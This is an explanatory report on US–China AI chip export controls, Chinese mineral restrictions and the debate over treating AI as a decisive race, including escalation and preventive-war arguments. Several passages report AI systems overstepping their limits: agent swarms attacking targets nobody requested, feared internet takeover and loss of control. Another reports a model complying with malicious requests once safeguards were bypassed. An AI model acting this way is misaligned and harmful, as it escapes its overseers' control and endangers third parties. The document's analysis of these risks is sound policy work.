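# Escalation risks in US–China relations from treating AI as a decisive race

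## Chips, critical minerals and the idea of an AI race

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts exports of goods that the other's industries need. The United States limits China's access to the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. China limits exports of several metals used in electronics, motors and weapons, including gallium, germanium and the rare earths. Many American officials, heads of AI laboratories and analysts defend the chip restrictions by describing AI as a race whose winner will gain a lasting advantage over every rival. Critics argue that this framing and the policies it supports make a serious conflict with China more likely.

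### How AI chips are made

An AI system learns by running simple arithmetic on huge amounts of data, and it runs more arithmetic every time someone uses it. Ordinary processors are slow at this work. AI chips, also called accelerators, carry out many operations at once, and developers link thousands of them in data centres. Chips and the computing time to run them take up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

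The American company Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and its chips supplied over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest. These companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories etch the circuits onto silicon. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex machine in the process, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to draw features smaller than a virus.

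TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Its American expansion began operating in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) notes, but most of its factories remain in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. China's main alternative is Huawei, which designs its own Ascend chips and has them made through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

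### What the chip controls restrict

"Chip controls" here means the US rules, in force since October 2022, that restrict China's access to AI chips above set performance thresholds, the machines that make them, parts such as high-bandwidth memory that Chinese factories struggle to produce, and rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules. The US can regulate a chip made in Taiwan because it claims authority under its export rules over many foreign goods that depend on American technology.

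Under these rules, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for some years they appeared free to rent time on them abroad. Data centres sprang up in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A BIS rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this practice. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of computing capacity, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Shipments of advanced chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.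 The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports another exemption, for systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

Despite the export controls, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through the end of 2025. The H100 was Nvidia's flagship chip in 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, compared with Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million for the whole world. So China has far less computing power than the United States and its partners even with the smuggled chips, although these numbers alone don't show how much of the gap the controls caused.

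### What gallium, germanium and rare earths are for

China's counterpart to the chip controls is a set of licensing rules and bans on mineral exports. Gallium goes into compound semiconductors, which do certain jobs better than silicon. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual mineral statistics, lists lasers, light-emitting diodes, solar cells, telecommunications equipment, high-performance computers and defence electronics among its uses, and finds no effective substitute in many of the defence applications. American companies used only about 19,000 kilograms in 2025, roughly 2 per cent of what China produced, and US imports of gallium metal cost an estimated $15 million.

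*Germanium*, the companion chapter (Tolcin, 2026), lists optical fibre as the metal's largest American use, followed by infrared lenses (for night vision and similar equipment), then semiconductors and solar cells, then radiation detectors. Gallium and germanium are both by-products. Producers recover gallium while processing aluminium and zinc ores, and germanium from zinc and coal. Because a smelter does not process more zinc when germanium becomes more expensive, supply responds weakly to price, as the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, points out.

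Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but rarely found in rich deposits and hard to separate. Permanent magnets account for around 95 per cent of their consumption by value, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium and praseodymium, often with dysprosium and terbium to improve performance. They are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, medical equipment, aircraft, weapons and AI data centres.

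China's share varies a good deal by material and stage of production. The rare-earth mining figure below is based on tonnages in the Geological Survey chapter *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). The newest refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) quotes the Geological Survey's estimates for antimony (used in flame retardants and some semiconductors) and graphite (used in batteries), both of which China also restricts.

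| Material and stage | China's share of world supply | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, primary low-purity metal | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium, refined metal | Largest producer; no share given | 2025 | Tolcin |
| All rare earths, mining | 69% (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes) | 2025 | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Rare earths, refining | 85% | 2025 | IEA |
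| Permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Natural graphite, mining | About 80% | 2025 | The Business Times |
| Antimony, mining | 36% | 2025 | The Business Times |

The Geological Survey gives no percentage for germanium because most producers do not publish their output. The two mining figures for rare earths differ partly because the IEA counts only the elements that matter for magnets, while Johnston's tonnage for China is the official production quota, which leaves out undocumented mining. China's refining share has fallen from above 90 per cent in 2023 because of new American projects and higher Malaysian output. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives a share of 84 per cent for 2025, based on IEA data.

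This dominance has little to do with geology. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced primary gallium until the 2010s, and Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia still have idle capacity to produce 100,000 kilograms a year, several times what the United States uses. The United States is the second-largest miner of rare earths and a net exporter of ore concentrates, yet it relies on imports for 67 per cent of the rare-earth compounds and metals it consumes. It lacks refining and magnet-making capacity, which opening another mine would not provide.

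These materials also bear mostly indirectly on AI itself. AI processors are made from silicon, while gallium, germanium and rare earths are used mostly in the equipment around them, such as power electronics, optical links and magnets. A Chinese cut-off would therefore hit carmakers, telecommunications firms and arms manufacturers at least as hard as AI laboratories.

### Licences and bans

Both governments restrict exports through licence requirements and bans, which headlines often conflate. Under a licence requirement, an exporter must apply for permission before shipping. Officials can approve, delay or refuse the application, and they learn who the buyer is and what the goods are for. They can also become stricter or more lenient without issuing a new rule. A ban makes every shipment to the banned destination unlawful, so there is no licence to apply for. Some arrangements fall between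 the two. For example, China has begun to issue general licences to selected rare-earth exporters, who then don't have to apply separately for each shipment.

Germanium gives a rough measure of how much more a ban restricts American supply than licensing does. China has required licences for germanium exports since August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. American imports of germanium metal were 22,000 kilograms in 2023 and 21,000 in 2024, when licensing alone applied for nearly the whole year. Under the ban they fell to an estimated 7,000. Licensing did hurt the rest of the world, though. Tolcin reports that China's exports to all countries fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 18,787 in the same period of 2024.

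The outcome for gallium was quite different under the same pair of measures. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, at an average price about 30 per cent higher. Buyers evidently found the metal in other countries, but much of it probably came from China originally, since China produces 99 per cent of the primary supply. Resale through other countries can therefore weaken a ban aimed at a single country.

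Lifting a ban does not restore free trade. When Beijing suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in November 2025, exporters still needed government approval, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported. The American chip controls are just as hard to label. They are formally licence requirements. Katten stresses that the November 2026 rule does not ban US chips, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that BIS will review data-centre applications case by case. But if officials refuse every application, a licence requirement has the same effect as a ban, so a rule's wording is a poor guide to its severity.

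### What people mean by a race

In its weak sense, "AI race" means only that American and Chinese developers compete, which nobody disputes. Race framing goes further and describes AI development as a contest with a finish line, whose winner gains a lasting and decisive advantage. Both senses appear in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US chip rules from January 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the RAND research institute, described the Biden administration as asking how to keep AI leadership in the United States. This fits the weak sense, since a country can lead for decades in a contest that has no end. The subtitle, "Can Biden Secure the AGI?", fits the stronger sense because it presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work, as a prize that one side takes.

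A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state overpower its rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. This is a demanding standard, because a country with better drones, better hackers and a faster-growing economy would still have to fear a nuclear-armed opponent. "Short timelines" is the view that AI able to transform the economy or the balance of power will arrive within a few years.

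People often hold these beliefs together, but they don't have to. Someone could expect transformative AI by 2030 and also expect rivals to copy it within months, leaving no lasting winner. It is also not obvious how to tell who is ahead. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China with 35, while China leads in research publications, citations and patent grants.

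Chip controls can be justified without framing AI as a race. The stated aim of the October 2022 rules was to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputers that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Someone who rejects the idea of a finish line can still support the controls for this military reason.

The tariff war is separate from both the race language and the export controls. The truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at Busan in October 2025 covered farm goods as well as tariffs. Under its latest extension, The National reports, China is suspending a 24 per cent tariff on American goods while still charging 10 per cent. Harm is hard to attribute to any one policy because the two governments negotiate over tariffs, chips and minerals together. According to The Business Times, China banned exports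 of gallium, germanium and antimony in retaliation for American chip curbs, then suspended the ban as part of a truce that covered tariffs and soybeans. The same newspaper describes mineral controls as China's leverage in the trade war of 2025. If a car factory stops for lack of magnets during a tariff dispute, that loss is little evidence about AI policy. Likewise, harm from a chip control counts against race framing only to the extent that officials would have chosen a milder rule without that framing.

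### The question and the present position

Escalation between the United States and China over AI means each government answering the other's restrictions with heavier ones, with war as the extreme case. It could reduce production in industries that have little to do with AI, raise the danger of fighting over Taiwan, and leave fewer chances to work jointly on the hazards of AI itself. Many of the people who would be harmed, such as European car workers, Malaysian data-centre operators and the Taiwanese, have no vote in either country. Treating AI as a race would justify these harms only if four conditions held: being first brought a large and lasting advantage, the controls slowed China enough to matter, the delay fell in the years when that advantage was at stake, and China's countermeasures did less damage than the lead was worth.

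As of late November 2026, the trade truce holds. China has suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, and its newest rare-earth controls until 10 January. Its older licence requirements remain in force. The United States has just extended its chip controls to rented computing power. China's Commerce Ministry calls the new rule a breach of understandings between Trump and Xi, and has warned of countermeasures if the United States goes ahead.

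## The case for keeping a lead over China

Supporters of an American lead in AI make two arguments. The first is that the first state to build far superhuman AI could overpower every other, so democracies must not let an authoritarian government get there first. The second, which doesn't depend on anyone winning a race, is that AI already helps armies, hackers and secret police, so China's forces have weaker tools for every year that China has fewer good chips. Many people believe both arguments, and both lead to chip controls. But a lead that settled the balance of power for good would justify losing a great deal of trade and even some risk of conflict, whereas a delay in Chinese drone software would justify much less.

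### The winner-take-all argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known statement of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays whose chapter on China is *The Free World Must Prevail*. He had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI. The company fired him in April 2024, and he went on to found an AI-focused investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course guide from Aalborg University. His argument goes roughly as follows:

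1. AI systems become able to do AI research, so each generation helps to build the next and progress speeds up sharply.
2. A small lead at that moment grows into a large one.
3. The leader puts its AI to work on weapons and industry and gains a decisive advantage, even over states with nuclear deterrents.
4. An authoritarian government with that advantage could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
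5. The United States and its allies must therefore get there first, and with time to spare.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is more cautious about whether a small lead would grow. He writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that a lead in superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people) could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of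 one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally wide gap, because vast numbers of automated scientists could complete a century of military development in under a decade. He adds that a lead of a few months might do if progress is fast enough.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome these too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is the least supported part of his argument. He cites one real case of missile defence, Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of 300 missiles. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could have destroyed three cities.

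Amodei's argument relies less on particular weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines a country with 100 million such minds, which could assign ten million to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His case doesn't require disarming China's nuclear forces, but without doing so the leader would have a very large advantage, not a decisive one.

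Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve systems that can correct their mistakes. His argument about authoritarian rule therefore does not depend on Americans having better values. Coups and revolts have ended past dictatorships because soldiers and police stopped obeying, and robotic forces controlled by one leader would remove that check. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly, but he thinks its record makes that a bad bet. Amodei has a similar fear about governments at home and proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

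The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the atomic bomb, but only for four years. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, argues that the "Free World" must win the AGI race, but warns that even the winner would face existential risks.

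The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but much of what it means by winning is market share, which a country can gain and lose indefinitely. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, points out that the plan emphasises exports of the American "technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that other countries would build on. Amodei thinks this treatment of AI as a matter of trade policy badly underrates the technology, which he compares to nuclear weapons.

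### Why the argument centres on chips

Amodei's case for chip controls starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly and predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. The cost of training a model of a given quality also falls, he guesses by about fourfold a year. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at low cost in January 2025, many people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei replied that developers spend every saving on training a smarter model, so their demand for chips keeps rising. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require tens of billions of dollars and millions of chips, compared with the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had.

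If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. If it could, both sides would have them, but Amodei does not accept parity as a safe compromise. He does not expect the balance to be stable, because China has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses, so it might pull ahead. He says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance and that everyone, including people in China, should have the medical and scientific benefits of AI. Chhabra (2025), who presented Anthropic's position to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up.

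Aschenbrenner was much less sure that chips would decide the race. He praised the chip controls, but he thought the Chinese chips of 2024 were good enough, even though they gave only a half to a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. His greatest fear was that Chinese spies would copy the main algorithms or a finished model from a poorly guarded American laboratory, which would erase the American lead however few chips China had.

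So far Amodei has been closer to the truth about Chinese chip production. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's output, measured in computing performance, will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But he seems to have been too relaxed about smuggling. He wrote that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, not far below a million, and the top of its range is well above that.

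America's large lead in chips has not produced a large lead in models. Anthropic estimates that American models are ahead by "at least several months", and calls even this uncertain. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. Chinese developers have also become more efficient. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data from the firm Larridin suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks the firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models.

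If efficiency explains much of China's progress, tighter controls will widen the lead less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic answers that developers find efficient methods by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power. That is plausible, but it implies that China should already be falling behind, and the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

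### The case without a finish line

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can suggest "that there is a finish line". The company instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage, in which the quality of the best models matters most but adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability also count. On this view, the United States benefits from chip controls if they leave China's armed forces and security services with worse AI than they would otherwise have, even if it never wins permanently.

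The Biden administration defended the controls in much this way. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then the president's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This aim makes sense in a contest that never ends, but it gives officials no point at which to stop adding restrictions, because any Chinese improvement reduces the lead and becomes a reason for another one.

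In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its 2022 export controls, which had still allowed Nvidia to sell its H800 chip to China. According to Mondaq, BIS stopped using the speed at which chips exchange data as a test and instead used total processing performance and "performance density", roughly the performance a chip packs into a given area. This brought the H800 under the controls. BIS also added more kinds of chipmaking equipment, extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments from reaching China indirectly, and blacklisted 13 more organisations for their work on chips and AI. It said it wanted the rules to cover items useful for training advanced AI "for potential military applications".

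Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's restrictions also came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. By January 2025 the rules also covered the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although no publicly available model was then above the threshold. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, told ChinaTalk that this part of the rule was about a future risk that "you might call" AGI. It is therefore hard to tell from the published military purpose how strict the controls would have been if nobody in government had held that belief about AGI.

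There is good evidence that China uses AI in the ways that worry defenders of the controls. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. More capable AI would reduce the cost of such surveillance and the number of people needed to run it.

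It is less clear that chip controls would prevent much of this. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang before the controls existed. DeepSeek has published the weights of its models, so no export rule can take them away from the Chinese military, and running a model to direct drones takes far less computing power than training a new one. The controls can delay future Chinese models and limit how widely China uses them, but they can do little about the systems it has now.

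A lead can be valuable even if it only delays China. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have exploited those bugs before anyone fixed them. Even a few months' lead is useful here, because repairs take weeks and many are permanent.

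Some supporters of export controls dislike the race language. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

### What defenders expect China to do anyway

Critics warn that chip controls push China to compete harder and retaliate. Defenders reply that American restraint would change little. Anthropic points out that China launched Made in China 2025, its plan to dominate advanced industries, and a large state fund for chipmakers years before the controls. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese leadership to mobilise once it sees AI revenues soar and software engineers automate their own work, whatever Washington does. On this account, American progress itself provokes the Chinese effort, and the United States could avoid provoking it only by giving up that progress.

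Recent chip sales offer some support for this case. The United States now lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports few orders and says that China is trying to build its own supply. If China wanted only to buy American chips, it would have bought more of them. But the controls themselves could have caused this behaviour, if four years of changing rules have led Chinese companies to avoid depending on American suppliers.

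Defenders can also argue that China might use its hold on rare earths and gallium to gain leverage over the United States with or without a dispute about chips. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that China would have tried to make its own chips anyway, which its long-standing industrial plans make very likely. Those plans do not show that it would have banned gallium exports without the chip rule that the ban retaliated against.

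Defenders also argue that weakness is more dangerous than strength. Anthropic says a commanding American lead would deter aggression and give the United States leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In its scenario for a close contest, Chinese hackers gain access to more American infrastructure, and American defenders have no better tools than the attackers. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend one another, deny chips to outsiders, and admit countries that meet its standards. He hopes the whole world would eventually join.

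Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal, but only once it is clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on its weapons and rules on safety. He expects Beijing to agree because it would have no better option.

Until then, he acknowledges, the situation would be extremely dangerous. He writes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", because the side falling behind would have only a short time to disable its rival's data centres. He also notes that forecasts of AGI around 2027 coincide with forecasts of when China will be ready to invade Taiwan. Critics of race framing cite this admission in their arguments. The danger of war is less of a problem for the military case for the controls, because a state that expects to compete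 for decades has less reason to gamble on a war this year. But that case loses this advantage if Chinese leaders believe the United States is trying to win outright.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because of the danger from AI itself. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical point to make sure they can control a new system. He argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for this purpose, but that with a two-month lead it would rush ahead for fear of China.

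Anthropic agrees, and adds that in a close contest companies would test models less before releasing them and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

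*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on companies to use some of the lead to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei's reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his position, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

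In May, Anthropic estimated the US lead at several months, which is too short to allow a delay of one or two years. It hoped that tighter controls and action against distillation would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and Kumari reports that Amodei expects such measures to widen the lead over three to five years. But he also fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of OpenAI's swarm could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers. By his estimates, the danger could arrive well before the United States has a lead long enough to deal with it.

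The lead might last longer if China slowed down whenever the United States did. *America First*, an essay on the proposal, suggests that this would happen to some extent because progress at American laboratories contributes to progress in open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation. But Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. If it succeeded, Chinese progress would depend more on China's own chips and researchers, and an American pause would slow it less.

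Chip controls may have another limit, based on a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that is described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The model is of a two-player race in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

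Several competing companies hold the American lead, and none of them can pause for long without losing ground to the rest. Amodei therefore wants them to agree on limits together, which would require government support and an exemption from competition law. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within two days. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

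Trump's answer shows a weakness in the claim that a lead provides time. A lead lets a government slow down, but a government that thinks the winner takes everything has the strongest reason never to do so. The claim works better for people who want a lead for ordinary military reasons, since they can give up a few months of it without believing they have lost everything.

### How officials argue in late 2026

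Bessent has used both arguments within a few months. In September he said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. That makes sense only if the lead is decisive. On 20 November, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. This argument is more modest, and would be a good reason for a lead even if neither country could ever win. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the two leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations.

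The administration's chip policy is milder than its language about winning. In January, Amodei called the plan to sell H200s to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). His objection is reasonable if a Chinese lead would make everything else irrelevant. Trump allowed the sales anyway, which suggests that his government weighs chips against trade and other interests, as it would in an ordinary rivalry. Bessent says the H200 is the upper limit of what China may buy and calls this a "very firm line".

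He also thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A gap that large could give the United States some room to slow down for safety, at least while the controls hold. Bessent instead promised tighter limits on the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

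## The case that race framing creates the danger

Critics of race framing disagree about whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Some accept that superintelligence would, but argue that no government should race to build it, because a rival who believes the same thing has good reason to attack before the system is finished. Others deny that a lead in AI could be decisive, or that China is seeking such a lead, and say that Americans may create a dangerous contest by insisting that it already exists. Either argument, if correct, would undermine the case for racing.

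### Racing for a prize that is real

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and work out what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the state that builds it first. The second is that governments are rational and well informed, meaning that they understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. The case for racing needs the second assumption because a Chinese leadership that did not understand the stakes would not be competing for them.

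The assumption about decisive advantage requires military power to jump when superintelligence arrives. If it rose gradually, other states would build similar systems, or would see the outcome coming and intervene in time. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman therefore distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general lead in technology, which they say need not involve such a race. Their argument does little to weaken the ordinary military case for chip controls.

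The argument implies three dangers for anyone who races, and war is the earliest. A nuclear power is safe from conquest because it can retaliate after an enemy strikes first. If American superintelligence could remove that ability, China and Russia would have reason to treat a nearly finished system as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear war. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

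The next danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it must be more likely, and worse, if the racers are right about decisive advantage. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. It would have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of all its rivals, and methods that controlled one version might fail on the next before researchers could develop new ones. A race would also draw money and staff away from safety research.

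Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need very capable models to study, and that such models may eventually do much of the safety research themselves, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before arguing against racing. But the argument better supports continuing to build powerful models than rushing to build them. A developer who expects a rival to win within months has little time to act on what its researchers find.

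Even if the United States avoided war and loss of control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier and undermines the usual reason for wanting to beat China, which is to protect liberal democracy. Racing adds to the danger because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret. Some of the danger would remain without a race, because whoever controlled a superintelligence that the United States built slowly or with China would also hold extraordinary power.

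### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held:

1. **China has not grasped what superintelligence could do.** In that case China is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
2. **The United States hides how close it is.** This would be very hard, because foreign intelligence services could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Spies got important information even out of the original Manhattan Project.
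3. **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that an attack is not worth the risk.** This requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time to make its systems safe.

The last condition creates a problem for anyone who defends chip controls as a way to win. If the controls worked so well that Beijing gave up hope of catching up, they would remove one of its reasons not to attack. If they left the contest close, the United States would not have the spare months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want for safety work. Aschenbrenner also wants better security to stop Chinese spies from copying American models, but if China could not steal the results, it would have more reason to bomb the laboratories.

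This argument is weak because Chinese leaders could take seriously the idea that superintelligence would be decisive without being convinced of it. They could think there is a one-in-five chance that it would be, spend heavily on AI for that reason, and still consider an attack on a nuclear power far too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman reply that leaders might expect to keep a limited attack limited. That is possible, but the government would have to be very afraid of a system that nobody has built and not very worried about American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also overstate how easily a government could spot the superintelligence project. They expect the work to look different from civilian AI, but the leading American companies train their most powerful models and serve ordinary customers within the same business.

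### The trust game

Supporters of racing often see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In this game, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race.

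The table compares their payoffs with those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing. A higher number means a better result for the state in question. (In *The Manhattan Trap* the table fits the text only if the column player's payoff is read first.)

| Outcome for one state | Katzke and Futerman | Racers' view, per Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
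| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. So a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, and inspectors would not need to catch every violation to make an agreement worthwhile.

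This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, racing is worth 1 + 8*p*, and a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 10, racing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does, and above 10 it is always better. The payoff for mutual racing matters too. If racing alone is worth 8 and mutual racing 5, because both are less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman believe, the required probability that the rival holds back rises to 5/7, about 71 per cent.

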